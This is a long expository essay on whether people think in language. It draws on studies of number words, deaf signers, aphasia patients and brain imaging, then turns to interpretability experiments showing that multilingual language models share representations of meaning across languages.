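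Somebody also had to invent the first number words. *Making up numbers in Pano languages* (2025) describes speakers of Amazonian languages that have established words for little more than "one" and "two". As they trade more with outsiders, these speakers now borrow Spanish numerals or make up their own expressions. Because they have Spanish as a model, their case can't show how anyone first counted to seven, but a list of number words could have grown gradually from fingers or tally marks.

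The evidence supports a qualified form of the acquisition claim. In practice, people seem to need a learned sequence of symbols to get reusable concepts of exact numbers above about four. For most people those symbols are words, but these studies don't show that they have to be. The studies also don't support the medium claim for arithmetic in general, since people who have learned to count can later calculate on an imagined abacus.

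### Words for beliefs

Nicaragua also provided a test of whether people need language to understand that others can have false beliefs. Before the 1970s, deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with each other. A school in Managua that opened with 25 deaf pupils in 1974 had 251 by 1983, according to *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)*. The pupils created a sign language, and younger children who joined later developed it further, so the oldest signers had grown up with the least developed version.

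Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) compared these older signers, by then adults, with younger ones. They asked both groups to describe short videos and counted their signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing. Both groups also completed picture stories in which a character had not seen something change, a test that needs very little language. The older signers used few mental-state signs and mostly failed the test, despite having years more experience with other people. Two years later, those whose signing had developed also did better on the test.

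That improvement is hard to attribute to age, but learning signs like "think" may not have caused it either. People who learn such signs also have more conversations about why others act as they do, and those conversations may have taught them about false beliefs. Watching people doesn't seem to be enough, since *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* (2017) reports that adult homesigners lacked this understanding too. Deaf children of hearing parents often learn language late and are also late to understand false beliefs. According to *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (2025), both their vocabulary and their grasp of sentences such as "she thinks that the box is empty" predict their success on false-belief tests, even those with few or no words.

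Some infant studies suggest that understanding false beliefs doesn't require language. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds looked longer when a person searched where a toy really was instead of where she wrongly believed it to be. If babies understand false beliefs, the older signers in Managua should have understood them too, unless people need language to develop that early ability into one they can use in a story. But attempts to repeat such infant results have often failed, and a baby might expect people to search where they last saw an object without having any idea what those people believe.

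Early access to language also does not determine how well people do on harder problems about other minds. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* (2025) reviews a study in which deaf young adults did worse than hearing ones at understanding sarcasm, double bluffs and beliefs about beliefs. The few who had signed from birth did no better than the other deaf participants. The test was probably in written language, which could have put all the deaf participants at a disadvantage.

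## Reasoning after language is lost: aphasia and brain imaging

When a homesigner fails a test, the cause may be the lack of language or the lack of something else people normally learn through language. Adults who lose their language allow a cleaner comparison, because they had already learned to count, argue and guess other people's intentions in the usual way. Aphasia, the loss of language ability through brain damage, often follows a stroke on the left side of the brain. Someone with severe aphasia may be unable to tell "The man killed the lion" from "The lion killed the man".

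Neuropsychologists call it a dissociation when brain damage destroys one ability and spares another. If even one person clearly can no longer build or understand sentences but reasons as well as other people do, then adults don't need language for that kind of reasoning. A case in which a stroke takes away both language and reasoning proves much less, because one ability may have depended on the other, or the stroke may have damaged two neighbouring parts of the brain.

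If the man can still reason after losing language, that counts against the claim that people reason in language. People might still need language to learn to reason, since he had it when he learned. He may also have found a way of reasoning that healthy people don't use. Brain imaging can help here by showing whether healthy people's language areas are active while they reason.

### Arithmetic, causes and other people's beliefs

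Rosemary Varley, a British neuroscientist, has for many years studied a retired police officer called S.A. in research papers. An infection inside his skull destroyed much of the language area of his brain when he was in his forties. *Global aphasia and the language of thought* (Adams, 2020) describes how Varley and Michael Siegal tested his reasoning in 2000. They showed him a picture of an event, such as a car that had hit a tree, and he pointed to the likely cause, choosing among an alcoholic drink, a helicopter and an axe. In another test, he arranged pictures to tell a story and scored at the 84th percentile.

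Varley and Siegal also tested whether S.A. understood false beliefs. They showed him a pillbox full of buttons and asked what another person would think was inside. He couldn't understand the question as a sentence, so they had first taught him that a card with a thought bubble and the word "think" meant a question about belief, and that a card with the word "really" meant a question about fact. He made some mistakes but scored well above chance. Another patient, M.R., answered all five of his false-belief questions correctly.

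Deaf children who understand sentences such as "she thinks that the box is empty" tend to do better on false-belief tests. In *Intact first- and second-order false belief reasoning in a patient with severely impaired grammar*, Apperly, Samson and colleagues (2006) tested P.H., a man whose brain damage had impaired his understanding of such sentences. He still did almost perfectly on false-belief tests, including a nonverbal test of what one person thinks another believes. Understanding these sentences may help a child acquire the concept of a false belief, but an adult seems able to use the concept without understanding them.

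Arithmetic resembles grammar in some ways. Order matters in 59 − 13, as it does in "The man killed the lion", and brackets can be nested, as clauses can. In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) tested S.A. and two other men with severe aphasia, S.O. and P.R. The table shows the percentage each man got right on some of the language and number tests. Guessing would give 50 per cent on the sentences.

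| Test | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching spoken sentences like "The man killed the lion" to pictures | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Matching written sentences of this kind to pictures | 42 | 43 | 49 |
| Writing the word for a number of counters | 71 | 14 | 19 |
| Writing the digits for a number of counters | 100 | 100 | 100 |

All three men could still add, subtract, multiply and divide. They knew that 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 have different answers, and they could solve problems with brackets, such as 50 − ((4 + 7) × 4). They could also write a number between 1 and 2, then a bigger one still below 2, and so on.

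These men had almost no English grammar left, so they were not using it to calculate. It is harder to rule out that single words helped them. All three could match most spoken words to pictures, and each still understood most number words in speech or in writing. But S.O., a former university professor skilled in mathematics, calculated well although he could rarely write the word for a number. Digits seem to have been enough for him, just as skilled abacus users can calculate by imagining beads.

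### Locating the language network

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, combine cases like these with two decades of brain imaging. They report that some people with severe aphasia can plan, do arithmetic, find their way around, and make judgements about objects and events. They found no kind of thinking that requires language in adults, though they allow that someone may yet find one.

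They also point to people whose language is mostly intact but whose reasoning is impaired, such as many people with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder that causes intellectual disability. These cases show that language is not sufficient for good reasoning. This objection to the medium claim is weaker than the one from aphasia, because someone who thinks in English would still need memory and attention to think well.

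Part of their argument concerns what language is for. Chomsky has taken the ambiguity of words and sentences as a sign that language did not develop for communication. Fedorenko and her co-authors reply that ambiguity helps communication, because it lets speakers reuse short words and leave out what listeners already know. Thoughts don't seem to be ambiguous in this way, so ambiguity would be more surprising in a medium of thought. But the original purpose of language doesn't settle how people use it now, since they could have developed it for talking and later come to think in it.

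The imaging evidence depends on correctly locating the brain areas that process language. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024), in *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape of the human brain*, describe a network of areas, mostly on the left side, that respond when people understand or produce language. These areas respond to speech, writing and signing, and to both words and grammar. Their exact position varies from person to person, and they lie next to areas with other functions, so averaging brain activity across many people can mix the responses of the two. Researchers therefore first locate the network in each participant, for example by comparing the brain's response to sentences with its response to strings of made-up words such as "bizby" and "mape". They then measure how the same areas respond during another task.

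In brain imaging studies, the language network responds little or not at all when people do arithmetic, listen to music, or think about what someone else believes. Results for computer code are similar, even though code has its own grammar.

### Number rules, syllogisms and patterns

Formal logic had received less attention, although philosophers have often thought language matters most there. In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) studied it using both brain imaging and tests of people with aphasia. They scanned 29 healthy English speakers, of whom 17 did the number-rule and pattern tasks and 23 did the syllogisms.

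In the number-rule task, participants saw one list of numbers change into another and had to work out the rule. For example, the list 5, 7 might become 7, 5, 7, and they then had to say what 6, 8 would become. If the rule is to put a copy of the last number at the front, the answer is 8, 6, 8. Other rules included adding two to every number or removing repeats. After eight problems, the researchers revealed the rule and asked participants to apply it to two more lists. Comparing the two stages separates discovering a rule from using one.

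The syllogism task compared two kinds of argument:

- Easier: if the block is large, it is not yellow; the block is large; so it is not yellow.
- Harder: if the block is large, it is not yellow; the block is yellow; so it is not large.

Both arguments are valid and use almost the same words, but people find the second harder. Participants saw both valid and invalid arguments and had to judge which were which. Half the arguments used made-up words, as in "If the tep is ag".

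In the pattern task, participants looked at four geometric designs and picked the one that didn't belong. The harder versions required them to find an abstract rule, while in the easier ones they could simply see the odd one out.

The table gives the language network's average response as a percentage change in the scanner's signal. The first column of numbers compares the simpler condition with a resting baseline, and the second gives the change from the simpler condition to the harder one.

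| Comparison | Simpler condition | Change in harder condition | Statistically significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up words, then sentences | 0.74 | 1.55 | Yes |
| Applying a rule, then discovering one | 0.14 | 0.26 | Yes |
| Easier syllogisms, then harder ones | 1.94 | −0.04 | No |
| Easier patterns, then harder ones | −0.22 | 0.15 | No |

The language network responded when participants discovered a rule, but only about a sixth as strongly as it did to sentences. Even with this increase, it responded less than it did to meaningless strings of letters. Some participants may have silently described a rule with a word such as "reverse" without needing to.

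Ivanova and colleagues (2021), in *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, found that the brain's language network responds to some extent when healthy people judge whether a pictured event makes sense. People with severe aphasia can make the same judgements well, which gives some reason to think that a weak response in the network can be a side effect.

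The syllogism result is less decisive than it looks. The network responded strongly to both kinds of argument because participants had to read them. Comparing the two responses can reveal language processing only if that processing increases with the difficulty of the logic. A defender of the medium claim could say that people make both kinds of inference in sentences, and that the harder ones demand more of something else, such as memory. The number and pattern tasks avoid this problem because the network barely responded to them.

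Discovering rules and solving patterns instead engaged the multiple demand network, a group of areas on both sides of the brain that are active in many difficult tasks. Harder syllogisms engaged some other frontal and parietal areas more than easier ones did, but not this network. Logical reasoning may therefore involve several abilities, so findings from one task may not apply to others.

### The two patients

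Kean and colleagues also tested S.A., by then 78, and G.S., a man of 50 who had suffered a stroke two years earlier. Neither could reliably work out who did what to whom in a sentence such as "The diver splashed the dolphin". The researchers gave them the number rules on paper and a standard intelligence test in which they had to complete patterns. Their scores were:

| Patient | Number rules solved | Patterns completed |
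|---|---|---|
| S.A. | 19 of 25 | 25 of 30 |
| G.S. | 39 of 40 | 26 of 30 |

Neither man's score on the number rules differed significantly from those of 40 healthy people of similar ages. On the patterns, S.A. scored 2.3 standard deviations above the average for his age, and G.S. scored 1.8 above. G.S. could also use drawings to explain some of the rules he had found, including the one that reverses a list.

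Two patients are enough to show that such reasoning is possible without much language, but not how many other people could do it. Kean and colleagues point out that aphasia this severe is rare, and that patients with milder aphasia would be less informative because they might reason with whatever language they had left. S.A. had also lived with aphasia for more than thirty years, long enough to develop unusual methods. G.S., who did even better on the number rules, is less likely to have developed them.

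The patients did not attempt the syllogisms, because they could not have read them. The pattern test requires some deduction to eliminate wrong answers, but it also requires guessing a rule. The evidence that people can reason without language is therefore stronger for discovering rules than for pure deduction. A wordless task that tests only deduction would help to show whether people can also deduce without language.

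The study's title refers to a "language of thought", but its results mainly rule out candidates for the code used in this reasoning. Kean and colleagues find the probabilistic language of thought promising, but acknowledge that people might instead reason with something like pictures or with templates from past experience. Adams goes further, arguing that aphasia supports Fodor's theory. But a man who reasons without English might be using any of these formats, so his success doesn't show that he has inner sentences.

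### Patients who lose both abilities

Many people with aphasia have trouble reasoning. In 2005 Juliana Baldo and colleagues gave stroke patients a test in which they had to repeatedly work out the rule for sorting a set of cards. Patients with more impaired language tended to do worse. Duricy, Durisko and Fiez (2025), in *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy*, predicted that patients with more severe aphasia would be worse at exact arithmetic but not at estimating.

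Kean and colleagues reply that language areas lie close to areas involved in other kinds of thinking, and that strokes often damage both. The correlations could therefore arise even if reasoning never uses language. They could also arise if language helps with reasoning that people can do without it. For example, a person may be able to sort cards without words but do it faster when they can remind themselves of the rule in words. Cases like S.A.'s rule out only the stronger view that a person could not sort the cards at all without words.

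### Interfering with words

Researchers can also try to block language temporarily in healthy people through verbal interference, as Winawer and colleagues did with Russian speakers. If people do worse at a task while repeating words or remembering digits, they may have been using words to do it.

Doing two things at once is hard, so a drop in performance doesn't by itself show that the main task needs words. Kean and colleagues set out what a good experiment would require:

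- There must be a non-verbal extra task that is as hard as the verbal one when people do it alone.
- The verbal task must disrupt the main task reliably more than the non-verbal one does.
- The non-verbal task must disrupt some other activity, to prove that it can interfere with something.

They say many studies fall short of this standard. They also note that repeating syllables mainly occupies brain areas for hearing and producing speech, not the language network. A person who cannot pronounce words silently might still be able to assemble the structure of a sentence. Verbal interference can therefore also fail to disrupt a task that does depend on language.

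In 2023 Johanne Nedergaard, Mikkel Wallentin and Gary Lupyan reviewed 101 papers that used the method. They concluded that silent language probably helps people remember and sort things that have familiar names, keep track of their current task, and hold numbers in mind. They found less evidence that it helps people understand others' beliefs or reason about detailed visual material. Most of these findings fit the influence claim, since the words may only help people remember the steps.

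### Language in childhood

S.A. spoke English for about forty years before his illness. He may have needed language to learn to reason, then kept that ability after he lost language. Varley and Siegal accepted in 2000 that grammar might play a vital role in setting up a person's thinking. Kean and colleagues state that their results do not address this.

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson doubt that reasoning depends on language even in childhood. They cite evidence that the language network is already separate from the areas for reasoning by about the age of four. They add that deaf children who grow up with little access to language can still learn mathematics and reason about causes, though some of their reasoning develops late. But most four-year-olds have been talking for years, so a separation at that age doesn't show whether reasoning depended on language earlier. The adult homesigners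 in Nicaragua also had trouble with exact numbers above three. Studies of aphasia can't show whether those difficulties came from a lack of words, because every patient in them grew up with language.

### Whether the network is all of language

Other critics question whether these experiments measure language at all. Watumull (2024), in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, defends Chomsky's view that language creates thoughts and does not merely express them. Watumull defines language as an abstract ability to build structures, which people can use with words, musical notes or numbers. Watumull argues that brain scans and aphasia tests measure only how people use this ability, so they cannot show that it is absent. Similarly, a person with normal language who cannot read has trouble with one use of language but has not lost language itself.

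The comparison with reading is of limited help, because people who cannot read can still show that they have language by talking. S.A. cannot understand or produce sentences in speech or writing, so no linguistic task gives evidence that he has kept his grammar. Watumull could cite S.A.'s success with brackets and number rules as evidence, but "language" would then mean something other than English or any other natural language, something Watumull has described as effectively a language of thought. The medium claim is about natural languages, so this defence largely gives it up. The remaining disagreement is whether one inner mechanism builds both sentences and thoughts, as Chomsky believes. If so, we need an explanation of why damage can destroy its ability to process sentences but leave its ability to process numbers intact.

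Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025), in *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, argue that the method used to identify the language network is circular, because researchers define the network by its response to language and then report that it is selective for language. They also think that averaging over many sentences hides activity outside the network, and that real conversation, with its gestures and social setting, involves much more of the brain.

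The charge of circularity seems too strong, because areas chosen for their response to sentences might also have responded to logic, just as the multiple demand network responds to many tasks. But the language network does not do everything that language involves. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev report that it responds as strongly to a list of unrelated sentences as to a connected story, so other areas must work out how sentences fit together. This matters for long arguments, in which much of the reasoning lies in the connections between sentences.

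Hino, Umejima and colleagues (2025), in *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought*, hold that language is critically involved in conscious thinking. To look for what language and thinking have in common, they scanned native signers of Japanese Sign Language as the signers solved picture puzzles and watched signed stories. However, a brain area that responds to both tasks may be handling mental effort rather than language, because the areas for effort and language lie side by side. The scans are therefore most informative when they agree with what patients with aphasia can and cannot do, as they do for number rules and patterns.

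### The voice in the head

This evidence seems to conflict with the common experience of thinking in words. Hurlburt's beeper studies suggest that the experience is less constant than many people assume. In a 2008 study with Christopher Heavey, thirty students each described their experience at ten random moments. They reported inner speech in about a quarter of these and mental images in about a third. Some students reported no inner speech, while one reported it in three-quarters of theirs.

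In about a fifth of the moments, the students reported a definite thought without words or images, which Hurlburt calls unsymbolised thinking. In one of his examples, a woman wonders whether a friend will arrive in his car or his truck, but is not aware of any words or of a picture of either vehicle. Critics suspect that people fail to notice faint words or forget them before reporting them. Hurlburt answers that many participants expect to find words and are surprised when they don't.

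In 2024 Nedergaard and Lupyan compared 46 people who said they hardly ever talk to themselves silently with 47 who reported a great deal of inner speech. Those with little inner speech remembered lists of words less well and found it harder to judge whether the names of two pictures rhymed. They were no worse at switching between tasks, although earlier researchers had thought inner speech helps with this. The differences in memory and rhyming suggest that the two groups really do differ in inner speech, since merely describing their minds differently would be unlikely to affect their performance.

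Fedorenko told Nautilus that inner speech cannot be critical for complex thought, because a fair number of people report having none. Watumull replies to the same argument that people may use language without hearing an inner voice. His objection is reasonable, since introspection is no more reliable about the absence of words than about their presence. But hearing an inner voice doesn't prove that a person thinks in words either, because their conclusions could come from some other process that they don't hear.

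Suppose a woman is wondering whether she has time to buy milk before her train, and hears herself think "No, I'll miss it". That sentence leaves out the distance to the shop, the usual length of the queue and the time on the station clock, all of which she must have taken into account. Her experience is the same whether she weighed them in words she didn't notice or in some other form and put only the answer into words.

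Inner speech can be useful even if inference doesn't take place in words. Kean and colleagues suggest that words can store the partial results of thinking, as digits and diagrams can. Researchers have yet to test carefully whether words do this better than other symbols.

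## Shared meaning across languages inside language models

Strokes and brain scans give researchers only indirect evidence of how people represent meaning. With a language model, they can copy any activation, replace it and see what the model then writes. Many models also read and write dozens of languages, so researchers can ask of them, as of bilingual people, whether "dog" and the French "chien" lead to one representation of dogs or to two.

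### One map between two vocabularies

An early hint came from word embeddings, lists of numbers that reflect the contexts in which words appear. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, made separate sets of embeddings from English and Spanish text. They noticed that the words for one to five formed a similar pattern in both sets, but at different angles. A single linear map, which rotates and stretches all the English lists by the same rule, might therefore put each English word near its Spanish translation.

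They fitted the map to 5,000 common English words and their translations, then tested it on the next 1,000. The expected translation was the nearest Spanish word 53 per cent of the time and among the nearest five 75 per cent of the time. These figures somewhat understate the map's accuracy because the test counted synonyms as mistakes. But *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation* (2018) reports that the best map varies from one part of the vocabulary to another, so a single map fits only roughly.

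Such a match is only correlational evidence for common concepts. English and Spanish speakers write about the same world, so "dog" and "perro" tend to occur near words for barking and leads, and their embeddings end up in similar places. Only the researchers' map connects the two sets of embeddings, so the resemblance has no function in either. A multilingual model could also have similar activations for "dog" and "perro" but translate in another way, such as through a separate link for each pair of words. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the output changes as it would if the model used a common concept.

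### A mill in place of a skirt

Activation patching does this by copying an activation from one run of a model into another. *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with a model translating the Estonian word "seelik" (skirt) into French. The model first reads five Estonian words with their French translations, then reads "seelik" and should write "jupe".

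The researchers also run the model on two other prompts. One asks for the English translation of "molino", the Spanish word for a mill, and the other asks for the Russian translation of the Polish word for a mill. At the last token of each word, they copy the activations from a middle layer and every layer after it, then average them across the two prompts. They run the Estonian prompt again but overwrite the activations at "seelik" with these averages. The model now writes "moulin", the French word for a mill.

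Nothing in the Estonian prompt mentioned a mill, so that meaning must have come from the copied activations. Neither of the copied runs involved French, so the rest of the Estonian prompt must have led the model to answer in French.

If the activations had been tied to one language, the experiment should have failed. An activation that meant "the Spanish word 'molino', to be translated into English" might have made the model write "mill", or it might have been useless during a translation from Estonian. Averaging it with an equally specific activation from the Polish prompt would have made failure more likely, because the result would have mixed two language-specific codes.

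### Separating the language from the meaning

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, introduced this use of patching. They began with a simpler version on Llama 2 7B, a model with 32 layers. One prompt asked for the German word for a book in Italian, and the other asked for the French word for a lemon in Chinese. They copied the activation at the very end of the first prompt into the same place in the second, one layer at a time. The model's likeliest answer depended on the layer:

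| Layer replaced | Likeliest answer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | The Chinese word for a lemon |
| 12 to about 16 | "Limone", the Italian word for a lemon |
| After about 16 | "Libro", the Italian word for a book |

Copying the activation at the middle layers changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. At those layers, the activation apparently encoded Italian as the output language but did not yet encode the concept of a book. This order may be specific to translation, since Constanza Fierro and colleagues found the reverse order when models recalled facts.

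The result left open whether the model represents a book in the same way in every language, or has a German representation of a book and a special procedure for turning it into Italian. To test this, Dumas and colleagues ran five prompts that translated the same concept between different pairs of languages, averaged the activations at the word to be translated, and put the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt. If each activation were specific to a language, the average would have mixed incompatible representations, and the model should have done worse than with an activation from a single prompt.

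Instead, the correct Chinese word became more likely. Averaging several prompts that all used the same two languages did not help, so the improvement seems to depend on mixing languages. The researchers found the same improvement in several other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They suggest that averaging works like a majority vote, keeping what the languages have in common. English could still have shaped that common content, so it may not be neutral.

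Dumas and colleagues also put averaged activations into prompts that asked for a dictionary definition. The model's answers resembled published definitions about as closely as they did when it read the word itself. The average therefore carries enough information both to name a thing and to describe it.

Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* that even the instruction to translate is partly separate from the language requested. They extracted a pattern of activity from examples of translating English into one other language, such as French, and added it to the model's activations as it read a new English word. Correct translations into Spanish, Russian, Hindi and other languages also rose in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. This measure is lenient, because a word that rises from ten-thousandth place to five-thousandth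 counts as an improvement even though the model would still almost never write it.

### How the shared space develops

These experiments used finished models, which might have started with separate concepts for each language and merged them later in training. Körner and colleagues looked for this change in 26 saved versions (checkpoints) of EuroLLM-1.7B, a model trained mainly on European languages. They used 11 languages, three of which were not in the training data, and 256 pairs of concepts, all nouns, such as a mill and a skirt. The model had to answer in English, Russian or Chinese. Unlike Dumas and colleagues, who judged an answer by its first token, they checked whole words, since "organ" and "organizer" can begin with the same token.

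For most pairs of languages, translation from the averaged activations was about as accurate as ordinary translation, or more accurate, from early in training. Körner and colleagues also tried activations from a task in which the model only had to copy English words. If English concepts had formed first and the other languages had joined them later, these activations should have worked much better than the averages early in training. They did slightly better early on when the answer was in English, but when it was in Russian or Chinese, they did no better than the averages and sometimes worse.

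That counts against a long period of separate concepts, but even the first checkpoint came after the model had been trained on about 48 billion tokens, roughly a hundredth of the total.

The researchers then asked native speakers to check the answers and found that some of the apparent gains were not better translations. The French "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado. The model normally translated it as "avocado", which was marked wrong, but wrote "attorney" when given an average from other languages. Those languages don't share the ambiguity, so the average favoured the lawyer meaning. With the Spanish "mañana", the answer changed from "morning" to "tomorrow", although both are correct. In other cases, patching stopped the model from copying the original word. It had kept the French "tour" as "tour" in English, but with the average it wrote "tower".

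The improvement Dumas and colleagues found may have similar causes. If so, accuracy is a poor measure of how well the shared representation works, though the representation is no less shared. To keep the "lawyer" meaning of the French word "avocat" and drop the "avocado" meaning, the average must represent the two concepts separately, even though French uses one word for both.

Many of the wrong answers were also close in meaning, such as "dress" for a skirt or "arrow" for an archer. In Russian, more of the errors were wrong grammatical forms, probably because Russian words have so many. The model did worst with rare words. For some of the rarest French and Spanish words, patching produced more mistakes than ordinary translation, perhaps because the model had seen too few examples to connect the languages well.

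### Grammar in many languages

Words for mills and skirts refer to things people can see in any country. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) instead studied grammatical categories such as number, gender and tense in 23 languages, in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few patterns, called features. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as plural nouns.

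For each language and category, the researchers trained a classifier, a simple program that uses the model's activations to predict whether, for example, a sentence contains a plural. They identified the 32 features that most influenced each classifier. Up to half of these features were the same across languages, and one was among the most influential in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender.

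To test how much the classifiers relied on shared features, Brinkmann and colleagues removed every feature that at least two languages had in common. The average accuracy of the classifiers for Llama 3 fell to 61 per cent, close to guessing. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered accuracy to 64 per cent, so a few features common to many languages provided most of the information the classifiers used.

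However, the researchers had trained the classifiers themselves, and the model might not rely on the same features when it writes. To check, they had Llama 3 translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they greatly strengthened a single feature. This often turned a present-tense sentence into a past-tense one, or a singular into a plural, and rarely changed other grammatical categories. For some categories, one feature was not enough. They also had to adjust the strength for different languages, often to levels that would not occur naturally, and the model sometimes produced nonsense.

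Gender is among the features that Llama 3 uses across languages, although Ockham left it out of his mental language as irrelevant to truth. "Masculine" and "singular" also had about 41 per cent of their shared features in common, probably because words such as the French "il" express both. So a representation can be common to many languages and still concern language itself. It may help a model produce the right adjective ending without being part of any thought about the world.

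### Splitting a word into language and concept

If a model represents language and meaning separately, it should be possible to subtract the language from a word's activation and leave the meaning. Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, tried this on a version of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model, with 101 basic concepts in 135 languages. He treated the list of numbers for each word as a sum:

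word = overall mean + concept part + language shift + remainder

The overall mean is the average of all the lists. The concept part is the average for one concept across all languages, minus the overall mean. The language shift is the average for one language across all concepts, minus the overall mean. The remainder is what is left of a list after subtracting these three.

The real lists have 1,024 numbers, but an invented example with two numbers, two concepts and two languages shows how the method works:

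| Word | List | Overall mean | Concept part | Language shift | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English "water" | (13, 15) | (10, 10) | (3, 0) | (0, 4) | (0, 1) |
| English "fire" | (7, 13) | (10, 10) | (−3, 0) | (0, 4) | (0, −1) |
| Finnish "vesi" (water) | (13, 5) | (10, 10) | (3, 0) | (0, −4) | (0, −1) |
| Finnish "tuli" (fire) | (7, 7) | (10, 10) | (−3, 0) | (0, −4) | (0, 1) |

At first, "water" is about 6.3 from "fire" and 10 from "vesi". Subtracting each language's shift moves "water" to (13, 11), "fire" to (7, 9) and "vesi" to (13, 9). "Water" is then 2 from "vesi" and still about 6.3 from "fire", so the words group by meaning.

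When the model read single words, the concept parts accounted for 45 per cent of the variation in the real lists, the language shifts for 26 per cent and the remainders for 30 per cent. Mathewson then compared the average distance between different concepts with the average distance between words for the same concept in different languages. The first distance was 1.15 times the second before he subtracted the language shifts, little more than the 1.01 expected by chance, and 2.46 times the second afterwards. The ratio also rose between languages with different scripts, so shared spelling can't explain the increase.

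The remainders are too large to ignore, and they are partly systematic. In languages where "man" was displaced from its usual position, "woman" tended to be displaced in a similar direction, but unrelated words were not. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in how languages use words, like the small shifts that Chen and colleagues found in the brains of Chinese-English bilinguals.

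The model's representations of words for people and for natural things such as night matched most closely across languages, and those of pronouns matched least. Some languages have one word for "we" that includes the listener and another that doesn't, so there may be no single concept of "we" for the model to represent.

The common part of the model's representations may also partly reflect how languages in general divide up meaning, even though no single language determines it. Many languages use one word for tree bark and skin, and Mathewson found that pairs of concepts like this were closer together in the model even for languages that have a separate word for each.

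This evidence is only about geometry, because Mathewson did not change the activations to test the effect on the model's output. NLLB-200 was also trained on translations, which directly favors similar representations for equivalent words.

### Models that have learned only one language

To rule out that explanation, researchers can compare models that each learned from text in a single language. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, did this mainly with the Goldfish models, a family of small models with separate training texts and vocabularies. The texts for the main non-English models were at most 0.1 per cent English.

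The researchers first tested for correlation by giving two models the same sentences, each model in its own language, and scoring how similarly the models arranged them on a scale from 0 to 1. On one set of sentences the average score was 0.78, compared with 0.17 when they shuffled the sentences so that translations no longer matched. Scores were higher for models with more training data and for languages with similar grammar. Five larger models from different research groups gave similar results.

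They then fitted a rotation to map one model's activations onto the other's, using about 4,000 pairs of translated sentences, and tested it on new pairs. After the rotation, the nearest activation in the other model belonged to the correct translation 89 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent without it. A rotation preserves all distances and angles, so it could not have created the matching arrangement.

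Finally, Zhou and colleagues tested whether the similarity affects the models' answers by patching, which replaces one activation with another. Suppose the English model's prompt is "The capital of France is" and the German model's prompt is a German sentence about the capital of Japan. The researchers rotated the English activation for "France" and put it in place of the German activation for "Japan". The patch succeeded if it made the German model more likely to answer Paris. Across five languages, patches between models succeeded in 66 to 85 per cent of cases, compared with 76 to 98 per cent for patches within the same model and about half for random activations.

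This is a weaker test than the one with the mill, because Paris could become more likely without becoming the model's first choice. But the rotation carried usable information about countries and capitals even though the researchers had fitted it to whole sentences instead.

Zhou and colleagues found that English activations copied without the rotation did worse than chance. However, *Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?* reports that activations copied between Goldfish models without any learned adjustment moved predictions in the expected direction. The results may differ because the tests were different. Zhou and colleagues' result is easier to understand, because there is no obvious reason why separately trained models would store the same information in the same positions in their activations.

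The single-language models make it harder to attribute the common structure to translation or multilingual training. The structure seems to come from the world that people write about and from what human languages have in common. This is evidence that a system can learn from one language and develop an arrangement of meanings that is not peculiar to that language, though not that it can acquire concepts without language, since each model learned everything from text.

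### What the tests leave out

Most of the patching experiments used single nouns, many of them for easily pictured things. None of the studies patched the meaning of "although" or of a long argument. Most of the languages also had plenty of text online. EuroLLM could hardly translate Welsh or Swahili, which were missing from its training data, and Zhou and colleagues tested Amharic and Swahili only for similarity. Zhou and colleagues' patching experiments used models with about 125 million parameters, while Brinkmann and colleagues' models had 8 billion. None of the studies tested the leading commercial models of 2026, which may organise meaning differently.

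Untranslatable words are a particular problem because averaging a concept across languages requires a word for it in each one. Dumas and colleagues mention the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and close to nature, as a concept they did not study. Their definition test might work for it, since a researcher could copy the activation for the German word into an English prompt and read the model's definition. Even a good definition would not show whether the model uses the same concept when it reads English stories about people walking alone in forests.

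## Whether the shared meanings are neutral or shaped by English

A model can use the same representation of the concept "book" in every language even if it built that representation mainly from English text. English made up 89.7 per cent of the text that Llama 2 learned from, and Chinese 0.13 per cent. In 2023 an Estonian news article described a chatbot as thinking in English and translating into Estonian at the last moment. Many people assumed something similar about language models in general, but nobody had checked by looking inside one.

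### Reading an activation early

To predict the next token, a model scores every token in its vocabulary. It multiplies each number in its final activation by the matching number in a list it has learned for that token, then adds the results. Activations at earlier layers have the same length, so a researcher can apply this step to them too and see which token would score highest if the model stopped there. This method is called the logit lens, after "logit", the term for a token's score. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020.

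Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied it to Llama 2. One prompt asked for the Chinese translation of the French "fleur" (flower). The final layer correctly gave "花", but in some middle layers the most likely token was the English word "flower", although the prompt contained no English. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the first 40 favoured no language, the next 30 favoured English and the last ten favoured Chinese. English also preceded Chinese when the model filled in a missing word in a Chinese sentence.

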